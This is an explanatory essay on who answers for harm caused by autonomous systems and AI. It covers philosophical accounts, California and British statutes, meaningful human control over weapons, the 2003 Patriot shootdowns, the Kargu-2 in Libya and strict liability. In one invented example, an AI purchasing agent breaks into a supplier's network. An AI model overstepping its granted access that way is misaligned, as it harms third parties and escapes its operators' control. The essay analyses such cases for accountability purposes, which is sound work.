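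Königs disputes Sparrow's claim about just wars, arguing that an army can spare civilians, keep unintended harm in proportion and use the least harmful means available without anyone being to blame for a particular death. If the point is to respect the enemy, he thinks that saving even one life matters more than showing respect, and that respect can be shown in other ways. For example, a government could put up a monument, or commanders could hold a minute's silence.

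His reply about incentives is persuasive if outsiders can tell who was careful. When a machine's workings are opaque, a careless developer may look just like a careful one, and there is no agreement yet on how much testing is enough. The careless developer would still deserve blame, but might reasonably expect to escape it. The suggestion about monuments is weaker. A family whose son died while trying to surrender would probably want to know why the weapon fired and who decided to send it, and they cannot learn that from a monument.

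### Too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener thinks such a family is entitled to an explanation from a great many people. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he distinguishes being answerable from being to blame. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but most people would be appalled if he shrugged, called it bad luck and drove on. Adapting an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, Kiener explains that a reason to do something still applies after someone has failed to do it. A parent who promised a trip to the beach and couldn't manage it ought to go tomorrow, or at least apologise.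 The driver had reason to keep pedestrians safe. Now that a child is dead, the next best thing is to face the parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he had been taking care, and he wrongs them a second time if he refuses.

Many people affect how a driverless car behaves. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software speeds the car up when the road looks clear and occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but one foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Carol and Dan are both answerable, because both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes. So are the testers, the interface designers, the safety consultants and the officials who approved the car, provided that their work contributed. Involving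 more people doesn't make any one of them less responsible in this sense. A small contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, but doesn't remove it. Kiener leaves out only people who made no actual difference, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that never switched on.

He therefore finds an abundance of responsibility where Matthias found a gap, and he admits that abundance is a problem too. Nobody can question hundreds of people after every crash, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. He proposes that someone in a suitable position volunteer to answer for the crash. A company that does so was already answerable, but by volunteering it allows others to hold it to account without treating it unfairly.

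Matthias and Danaher could reasonably object that this changes the subject, since they were writing about blame and punishment. Kiener answers that an absence is a gap only if the missing thing ought to be there. If people reliably explained themselves to those they had harmed, it isn't clear what blame would add, unless the explanations revealed that someone was at fault.

That may be too hopeful. Kiener allows that a blameless person's answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed". Those words may mean a great deal when one lorry driver says them in person, but they could leave the parents little better off when they come from forty engineers and officials who each did a small job properly. The better argument for a duty to answer is that people usually discover fault by asking. In the earlier example of the fishing boat, the test manager who twice watched the munition stray would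 be found only because somebody had to account for the tests.

### Owning harm without being to blame

Trystan Goetze reaches a similar conclusion but gives the main duty to developers. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), he concedes more to Matthias than Kiener does, accepting that perhaps nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does. He is unimpressed by proposals to address this through strict liability or professional codes. They don't explain why developers in particular should bear the burden, and he looks for that explanation in ordinary life.

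If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, people expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help to clean up, even though they didn't pour it. Parents who merely scolded the child, as a stranger might, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Dog owners are in a similar position when their dog bites someone. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement". It exists where nobody can clearly separate one person's agency from the behaviour of someone or something else. An entangled person takes on some of the duties that a guilty person would have.

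Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data and the reward function, adjust the settings and decide when training is finished. Even when a system has largely programmed itself, their choices shape its behaviour. They are also usually best able to foresee and correct problems. Goetze therefore holds that when a drone kills a child, its developers, along with the officers and politicians who fielded it, should apologise, offer compensation, explain what happened and change the system. They might even have to give up military work. Developers may also take some credit when their systems do good, as a dog's owner may when the dog rescues a stranger.

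The comparison with parents suits a small team that built a system and still runs it, but it fits a company with thousands of staff less well. Goetze thinks that entanglement is stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more than citizens do. By that reasoning, an engineer who cares deeply about the work would owe the victims more than a colleague who is only there for the salary, which seems wrong. The victims need money and a repaired product, and it is mostly the company, not any individual engineer, that can provide them. Goetze's argument is stronger when applied to the company, since it also chose the data and decided when to release the system, and being the developer is an important part of what it is.

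### Laws in California and Britain

Two recent statutes turn parts of this view into law. One is California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, which applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*.

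*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, found no defendant who had succeeded with the excuse that the legislature was ruling out. The only attempt it cited was by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that judges would read it as forbidding any evidence about how an AI had behaved.

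The enacted text addresses that fear by stating that a defendant may still present evidence about causation, about whether the harm was foreseeable, and about the comparative fault of others, meaning their share of the blame. The injured person still has to prove every element of the claim. Suppose an AI agent doing routine purchasing for a retailer breaks into a supplier's network. If the supplier sues, neither the developer nor the retailer can defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But the developer can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen a break-in, and that the retailer gave the agent far more access than it needed.

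The first of those arguments is close to Matthias's. A developer who cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, and courts will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability amounts to the forbidden defence. Under the statute, a machine's autonomy does not by itself break the link between the harm and its makers, the way a free human choice sometimes can. The statute does not identify who is at fault in a given case, and it governs only civil claims.

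Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to authorise a car before it may drive itself on British roads, and a company has to accept the role of "authorised self-driving entity". The company, which will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, must be of good repute and financially sound, and it is responsible for making sure that the car keeps driving safely and legally. If the car starts running red lights, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from them is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

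The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. This protects the user from blame merely for being the nearest human. The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user fails to do so in the time allowed. Users still have duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

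The Act became law in May 2024, but most of this is not yet in operation because the main parts depend on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to allow pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody in the driving seat of a car in Britain has the immunity yet.

The British scheme resembles the arrangement Johnson thought people could make, in which a company agrees to be answerable before anything goes wrong. It also solves Kiener's problem of which of the many people involved to hold responsible. But the Act does not treat the company as the driver. The company generally faces regulatory penalties where a human driver might be prosecuted for careless driving, so people who want someone punished for a death may still be disappointed.

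### Blame for the deployment and blame for the death

Critics can accept nearly all of this view and still object that it fails to show who is to blame for the harm itself. If two firms release the same delivery robot after skipping the same safety tests, one robot might run over a child while the other never hurts anyone. The firms behaved identically, so if their wrong was releasing the robot, they seem to deserve the same blame. The death then adds nothing to what the first firm did wrong, and nobody seems to be to blame for the death itself.

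Lawmakers have long treated setting a dangerous device and killing someone with it as separate wrongs. Under the *Offences Against the Person Act 1861*, a person who sets a spring gun or mantrap in England with intent to cause death or serious injury commits a crime even if nobody comes near it. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it an offence merely to set one that is meant for a person and could seriously injure them. When spring guns did kill, American courts have convicted people of the killing itself. Judges in Iowa cited two murder convictions and one manslaughter conviction from Washington and South Carolina, all of people who were absent when the gun fired and had not chosen the moment.

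The principle behind this is that someone who takes an unjustified risk is responsible if the harm that made the risk unjustified then happens. The firm skipped tests meant to stop the robot from running people over, and the robot ran someone over. English law treats drivers in the same way. Dangerous driving carries at most two years in prison, but causing death by dangerous driving can carry a life sentence, even when the only difference is that someone was crossing the road.

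Some philosophers think the law is wrong to let luck make so much difference. If they are right, both firms are still to blame, and equally so, for risking people's lives. But only one of them has to face the parents of a dead child, and the duties that Kiener and Goetze describe apply to that firm.

The critics' argument is stronger when applied to Sparrow's bomber. If a commander gives a rifle to a soldier he knows is violent, and the soldier murders a prisoner, the commander is guilty of something less than murder, perhaps a form of manslaughter. Replacing the soldier with an autonomous weapon does not make the commander's conduct murder. Similarly, in England, the owner of a dog that kills someone while dangerously out of control faces up to 14 years in prison, but no one calls the owner a murderer or thinks the law has failed to identify one. The same could be true of the people behind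 the bomber.

A developer may also test its system carefully, and the system may then cause a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Kiener and Goetze would still have the developer explain itself and help put things right. These are substantial duties, but they don't give the victim anyone to blame. If being answerable requires being open to blame, then the people behind the machine are usually but not always answerable.

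## The view that people must keep control over the use of force

Many states and most campaigners against autonomous weapons think governments should forbid armies to use weapons in ways that might leave nobody answerable for the harm. They reason that somebody has to answer when a weapon kills people unlawfully. If no person chose the target, there may be nobody whom a court can convict or the victims' families can fairly blame, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. They conclude that people must keep enough control over a weapon that someone is already responsible for a bad strike before it happens.

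Sparrow concluded from similar premises that armies should not use such weapons at all. Under the milder view, a weapon could select its own targets as long as people keep "meaningful human control" over it, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the diplomatic debate. Most supporters also have other objections to autonomous weapons. They doubt that machines can tell civilians from fighters, and some think it is degrading for a machine to kill a person, however accurate the machine is. Neither objection depends on who is responsible, so both would remain even if a general accepted punishment for every mistake.

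### Tracking and tracing

Officials and scholars began using the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it required of an engineer or an officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no real say in what happens.

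Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is truly their own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going out to help a neighbour fails the first requirement, because he can see the reason to go but cannot act on it. A brainwashed man may meet the first requirement but fails the second, because the reasons he responds to are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to a weapon and its users together, because they treat the weapon as part of the process by which its users decide and act.

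Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the requirement that the process respond to reasons into a condition they call tracking. The system has to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If a commander would call off an attack on learning that there were children at the target, the weapon has to detect the children and hold its fire. It must also rely on relevant features to do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow, which appeared in most of its wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A munition that recognised rocket launchers by some equally irrelevant feature would stop hitting the right things when the surroundings changed.

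The relevant reasons may be those of the operator, the commander, the designers or the lawmakers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI agents, distinguishes the reasons closest to a system from the more distant reasons behind them, and warns that a system can respond flawlessly to the closest reasons but fail to respond to the more distant ones. A munition that attacks exactly what its target profile describes would fail in this way if the profile also fit a school bus.

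The requirement that the process be people's own becomes a condition called tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Philosophers usually apply tracing to one individual, such as a tired driver who should have stopped before falling asleep, but here it applies to a whole organisation.

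Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which tracing fails although nobody means any harm. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so there is a gap. The remedy is to train the commanders and make the programmers tell them the weapon's limits. An army that did neither would seem careless, which makes this gap less puzzling than the one Matthias described.

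Control in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and sends it on an unlawful attack for that very reason. She is guilty, but she is also in control, because the weapon is responding to her reasons and she understands it.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether understanding a system, as the definition requires, means knowing how it typically behaves or knowing its inner logic. If it means the inner logic, hardly anyone could meet the condition for a weapon that runs on a neural network. Knowing its typical behaviour seems a fairer standard, since gunners need to know where shells land but not the chemistry of the propellant. Kozlovski mainly argues that reasons do not always favour a single action. Two conscientious officers may disagree about whether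 to hit a rocket launcher parked beside an occupied house, and then there is no correct answer for the weapon to track. Somebody has to choose, either on the spot or by setting a rule in advance.

People who support human control also disagree about how late the human decision must come. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro, among others, insists on a human decision shortly before each attack. They reject this requirement because someone can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, but they doubt that the weapons of 2018 could have responded to the relevant reasons on an open battlefield.

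### War crimes, commanders and states

The argument for human control assumes that without it, nobody could be held to account. Under the law of war, this is largely true of punishing individuals for crimes, but much less true of holding the state responsible.

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, it is a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer who honestly mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher has committed neither crime, even if the mistake was careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness towards civilians was enough when it convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. No international court treats ordinary carelessness in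 choosing a target as a war crime.

Requiring a person to pull the trigger doesn't ensure that anyone will be punished for the harm. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed a car for hours, mistook its driver for a bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People chose the target and fired the missile, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Human control does provide a person who can explain what they saw. The Kabul crew would also have been guilty of murder if they had seen the children and fired anyway.

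Command responsibility does not fill the gap, because the doctrine concerns human subordinates. A commander commits a crime if troops under her effective control commit war crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a war crime, because it has no intent, and a commander cannot punish it. If an operator deliberately sets a munition to attack civilians, the doctrine applies to the operator's superiors in the usual way. Some lawyers would extend it to cover the machine as well. It would be simpler to create an offence of recklessly deploying a weapon, because the law would not have to treat the weapon as a soldier.

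A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that breaks the rules may have to pay compensation, and it is responsible for everything its armed forces do, which includes launching a machine. However, the state must have broken a rule. In the earlier example, the army that sank a fishing boat in peacetime had no right to hit anything outside the exercise area. In war, an army may lawfully kill some civilians if it does not aim at them, keeps the harm in proportion to the military gain and takes all feasible precautions. A careful strike based on a reasonable mistake may not be a breach, though lawyers disagree about this.

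States rarely pay under these rules, and when they do it takes a long time. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its part in a war that had ended almost twenty years earlier.

### A strike on a bus

An invented case brings these rules together. Two countries at war have both joined the Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I. A captain launches a munition that will search twenty kilometres of the enemy's main highway for up to an hour and attack any truck-mounted rocket launcher it finds. The munition classifies a bus with scaffolding poles on its roof as a launcher and dives into it, killing nineteen passengers. The captain learns of the bus from the news. A colonel had approved the mission, and a company had built the munition.

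Suppose everyone was careful. The company had tested the munition on loaded buses without a mistake, and the colonel had good evidence that the road was closed to civilian traffic. No court could convict the captain or the colonel, and the state may not have broken the law. The families would receive whatever the state chose to give them. Armies often make such payments without admitting fault.

If, however, the colonel sent the munition over an open highway after reading in a test report that it had attacked three loaded buses in twenty trials, the state has failed to take feasible precautions and owes reparation. A court that followed the reasoning in Galić's case might find the colonel guilty of a war crime. A conviction at the International Criminal Court would be harder to obtain, because prosecutors would have to prove that the colonel meant to hit civilians or knew that the civilian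 deaths would be clearly excessive. A court-martial at home for negligent killing or neglect of duty is more likely.

If the company hid the report, the colonel has a good excuse, and the company's managers might face prosecution for fraud or manslaughter. Suing would be difficult. The families' own courts generally cannot hear a claim against a foreign army for what it did in war. The attacking country's courts may refuse to hear claims about combat, and American courts have extended this protection to weapons makers.

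The case is simplest if the captain added buses to the target profile on purpose. That is a war crime, and if the colonel knew and did nothing, command responsibility applies.

The careful version is the only one in which nobody is to blame, and human control might not have helped there. A pilot at five thousand metres could also have mistaken the poles for launch tubes and been just as innocent. A supporter of human control who objects to the munition on grounds of responsibility must believe either that a person would have noticed more, or that it matters that a person decided to attack that particular vehicle, even if the decision was wrong.

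### Limits before launch

The ICRC's proposals would make the careless versions of this case much easier to judge. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter on commanders' responsibility, also records this call. Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The rules would also limit how long they operate, the area they cover and how many attacks they make, and would require that people can supervise them and switch them off in time.

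Under such rules the captain would have broken the law as soon as she launched the munition over an open highway, whatever it went on to hit. If states made this a crime, prosecutors would need to prove only that she knew the road was open, not what she had foreseen about the behaviour of a neural network. This seems to be the best argument for setting limits beforehand, because where and when a weapon was used is easier to establish than how someone expected it to behave. The limits would also have a military drawback, since wars on land are mostly fought over towns and roads, and a rule against using such weapons near civilians would keep them out of much of the fighting.

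*Meaningful human command* suggests that a commander could also draw up an "advance control directive" before a battle, setting out what an autonomous system may do in situations too fast for anyone to follow. This would be similar to an advance care directive, which tells doctors what to do if a patient can no longer speak for themselves. The commander's directive would record who had authorised what. But like a patient's directive, it would help only in situations its author had thought of.

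### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Since the 1980s, the United States Army has used the Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles and can fire without a human trigger. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the Patriot, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

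In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged this a substantial success. The crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of engagements, or two in eleven.

On 22 March a British Tornado was returning from a mission when a Patriot system wrongly identified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the system's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had lost power. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot crew had about sixty seconds to decide. Relying on the wrong identification,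 they gave the order to fire, and the missile killed both men on board. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this appears to mean only that it was working without its communications links.

The second shootdown, of an American Navy F-18 on 2 April, was much closer to an autonomous action. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false report of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge at battalion headquarters, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its seeker near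 the point where its target should have been, found the F-18 and killed the pilot. The order set off the launch in the way that a radiographer's button press sets off an overdose, without anybody having decided to shoot at anything.

The British and American inquiries into the loss of the Tornado did not blame the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that a battery following its rules for self-defence had misidentified the jet, and that several other factors had contributed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command agreed that the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement. After the second shootdown, an Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought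 the recommendation was unwarranted and a product of hindsight, because in both cases the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board found that the Army's operation of the Patriot was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but over Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board also noted that the electronic identification system had performed badly in many earlier exercises and that no one had properly fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control.

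During the war, after the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. The Army later began to teach crews to question the system's output, but according to Hawley, it did not lengthen their training much.

An unpublished 1992 paper by Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode, and an Army investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong. The Army had nevertheless reduced the training and experience of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", even with a person at the console. The case supports Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven on both conditions, because the system tracked electronic interference instead of missiles, and the people who understood its weaknesses were not deciding how to use it.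 But it is poor evidence that nobody was at fault. By Hawley's account, the Army had not acted on the research or on tests in which similar incidents had occurred, yet its board recommended reprimanding the tactical director on duty that day.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is the usual example of a weapon that may already have hunted people without a human trigger. The evidence comes from a March 2021 report by the UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya. In spring 2020, forces loyal to the Tripoli government drove back Khalifa Haftar's army. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire,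 forget and find" capability.

The panel established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya and that its transfer there broke the embargo, which the panel had to investigate, but not that any particular Kargu-2 had attacked on its own. The passage describes the weapon's capabilities but not the mode it was in at the time, and "remotely engaged" would also fit a drone with a pilot. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said later in 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence to the contrary.

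Even a fully autonomous attack would not necessarily have been unlawful, because soldiers who retreat without surrendering remain legitimate targets. Proving whether a person controlled the attack is the harder problem, since a piloted drone and one finding its own targets may be the same model on different settings, and they leave the same wreckage. Inspectors enforcing a rule on human control would need the drone's logs, and the army that launched it is unlikely to hand them over.

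### The case for relying on existing law

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that the law of war binds people, whatever weapon they use. It is already illegal for officers to launch a weapon if they cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. On this view, a treaty would restrain only the armies that obey the law now. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that American officials also find the word "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it may suggest that a weapon must depend on constant human input. They prefer "judgment", which an officer can exercise before launch.

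Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that commanders are already responsible for autonomous weapons under NATO's targeting procedures. Commanders who follow the procedures use a weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and they are to blame if they use it anywhere else, so he sees no gap in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that good procedures can amount to control, but they doubt that commanders know enough to apply them. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, on what a general would have to assess before each use, including how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could switch it off in time.

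The Tornado case counts against Roorda's argument because it shows that a procedure gives people control over a machine only if whoever wrote it understood the machine. Both inquiries found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, but two allied airmen still died because the rules assumed that the system's classifications were reliable.

A different argument is that machines may kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, its best-known advocate, points out that a robot is never frightened, angry or tired, and doesn't have to fire first to save itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them. An unmanned launcher could have waited for more information at the risk of losing only equipment. If Arkin is right, requiring a human decision before every attack would cause more deaths, and supporters of control would have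 to say how many deaths they would accept to have somebody to blame. Königs's point that saving a life matters more than showing respect applies here too. But armies have not published figures that would show whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions. Conditions matter a great deal, since the Patriot dealt well with Iraqi missiles but badly when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky.

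Some defence is also too fast for people to control. Hawley, who is wary of automation, accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to direct each step. When the Air Force required its specific permission for every Patriot launch, the warning times were often too short for anyone to get it, so the Patriot could in effect no longer be used in the war. Supporters of human control can allow for this by having an officer decide when to switch on the automatic mode, for how long and against which part of the sky. A ballistic missile is a military object by nature, so the ICRC's limits would permit roughly this arrangement. But as the F-18 case shows, such limits work only if the weapon can recognise what it is allowed to attack.

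Opponents of a treaty are right that a commander who recklessly sends out an autonomous weapon already breaks the law. But existing law is much less clear about what care requires with such a weapon. It does not specify how much testing is enough, how long a munition may search for a target, or how well an officer must understand the weapon. Without agreed standards on these points, it is hard to prove that anyone took too little care.

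### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed these standards for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding until it is drafted.

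Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Panama, Brazil and New Zealand led the push for a binding protocol. They and their allies argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The United States wanted voluntary norms that would leave each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Russia held that existing law already governs these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*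 (2026).

Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the final night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The experts must also work by consensus, so any member can still block a binding text in 2028.

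Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Løvold concludes that states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments have done this before. They agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate treaties that did not require everyone's consent, and the United States and Russia joined neither.

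## The view that someone should pay even if nobody was at fault

If everyone who planned and launched the strike on the bus was careful, the passengers' families may have no claim against anybody. A woman who loses a foot to a delivery robot faces the same problem. She needs treatment and an income, but under ordinary negligence law she gets nothing unless she can prove that someone was careless. Many lawyers and economists want the company behind the machine, an insurer or a public fund to pay for such injuries without anyone having to decide who was to blame.

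Courts look for someone at fault partly to compensate the victim and partly to give others a reason to be careful. On this view, the law can do both without finding anyone at fault. A company that has to pay for every injury its robots cause will prevent the injuries that are cheaper to prevent than to pay for. It only needs to predict roughly how often its robots will hurt someone, not which robot will do it, and it can include the cost in its prices. Matthias's point about unpredictability therefore matters much less.

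Neither the company nor the woman did anything wrong, but one of them must bear the cost of the injury. The company chose to run the robots, profits from them and can spread the cost over all its customers, so there is reason to charge it even though that may seem unfair. Its payment implies no guilt, so it does nothing about Danaher's retribution gap, the lack of anyone to punish.

Someone other than the machine's maker can pay. Since 1974 New Zealand has run a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in exchange they mostly cannot sue. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A public fund can get money to victims quickly, but it gives companies little reason to make their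 machines safer unless each company's contributions rise with the harm its machines cause.

### Dynamite, tigers and defective products

Strict liability is much older than computers. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired competent contractors to build a reservoir, but the water burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless himself.

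American courts apply a similar rule to activities they call abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The activity must be uncommon and carry a serious risk that care cannot remove. People who engage in it are liable for foreseeable injuries caused by what makes it dangerous, so a tiger's owner pays if the tiger bites a visitor but not if the visitor trips over something in its enclosure.

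The American law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the same way. His main reason is that courts examine too little of what people do when they decide negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that ran the usual tests before releasing a model would probably not be liable if a criminal got round its safeguards, even if its engineers expected this. The court would not ask whether the company should have released the model at all.

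Courts might not accept the comparison with tigers. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable when a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. The judges reasoned that such leaks come from carelessness, which negligence law can deal with. That reasoning also fits a warehouse robot that reliably stops when someone crosses a light beam, but a model whose developer discovers some of its dangerous abilities only after training it is more like a tiger.

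Most people injured by a machine would rely on product liability instead. California's highest court established the modern American rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home workshop tool and struck a man on the forehead. He did not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, only that the tool was defective. Courts now distinguish defects in manufacture, design and warnings, and liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects.

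A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, as the positioning chip did in the munition that hit the fishing boat. The manufacturer has to pay however careful it was. For a design defect, most American states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A warning is defective if reasonable instructions would have reduced such a risk. Deciding whether a design or warning was reasonable is much like deciding whether the manufacturer was careful, although the jury is officially judging the product.

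This matters for AI because every copy of a program is the same. If a robot's vision software mistakes a foot for a shadow, all the robots in the fleet have the same weakness, so the woman has to show that a better design was available. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that lawmakers could treat physical harm by AI as they treat manufacturing defects, with no proof of fault, but notes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has mostly not developed that way.

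### What a safeguard is worth to the company

Suppose a company runs a fleet of delivery robots. Each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A better braking sensor would cost $30,000 a year and halve the chance of the accident.

The sensor prevents $50,000 of expected harm for $30,000, so reasonable care requires it. American judges often reason this way, following Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. If the company fits the sensor, an expected $50,000 of harm remains. Victims bear that harm under negligence, because the company has taken reasonable care, while under strict liability the company pays for it. A large company fits the sensor under either rule, so the choice between them mostly affects who bears the remaining harm.

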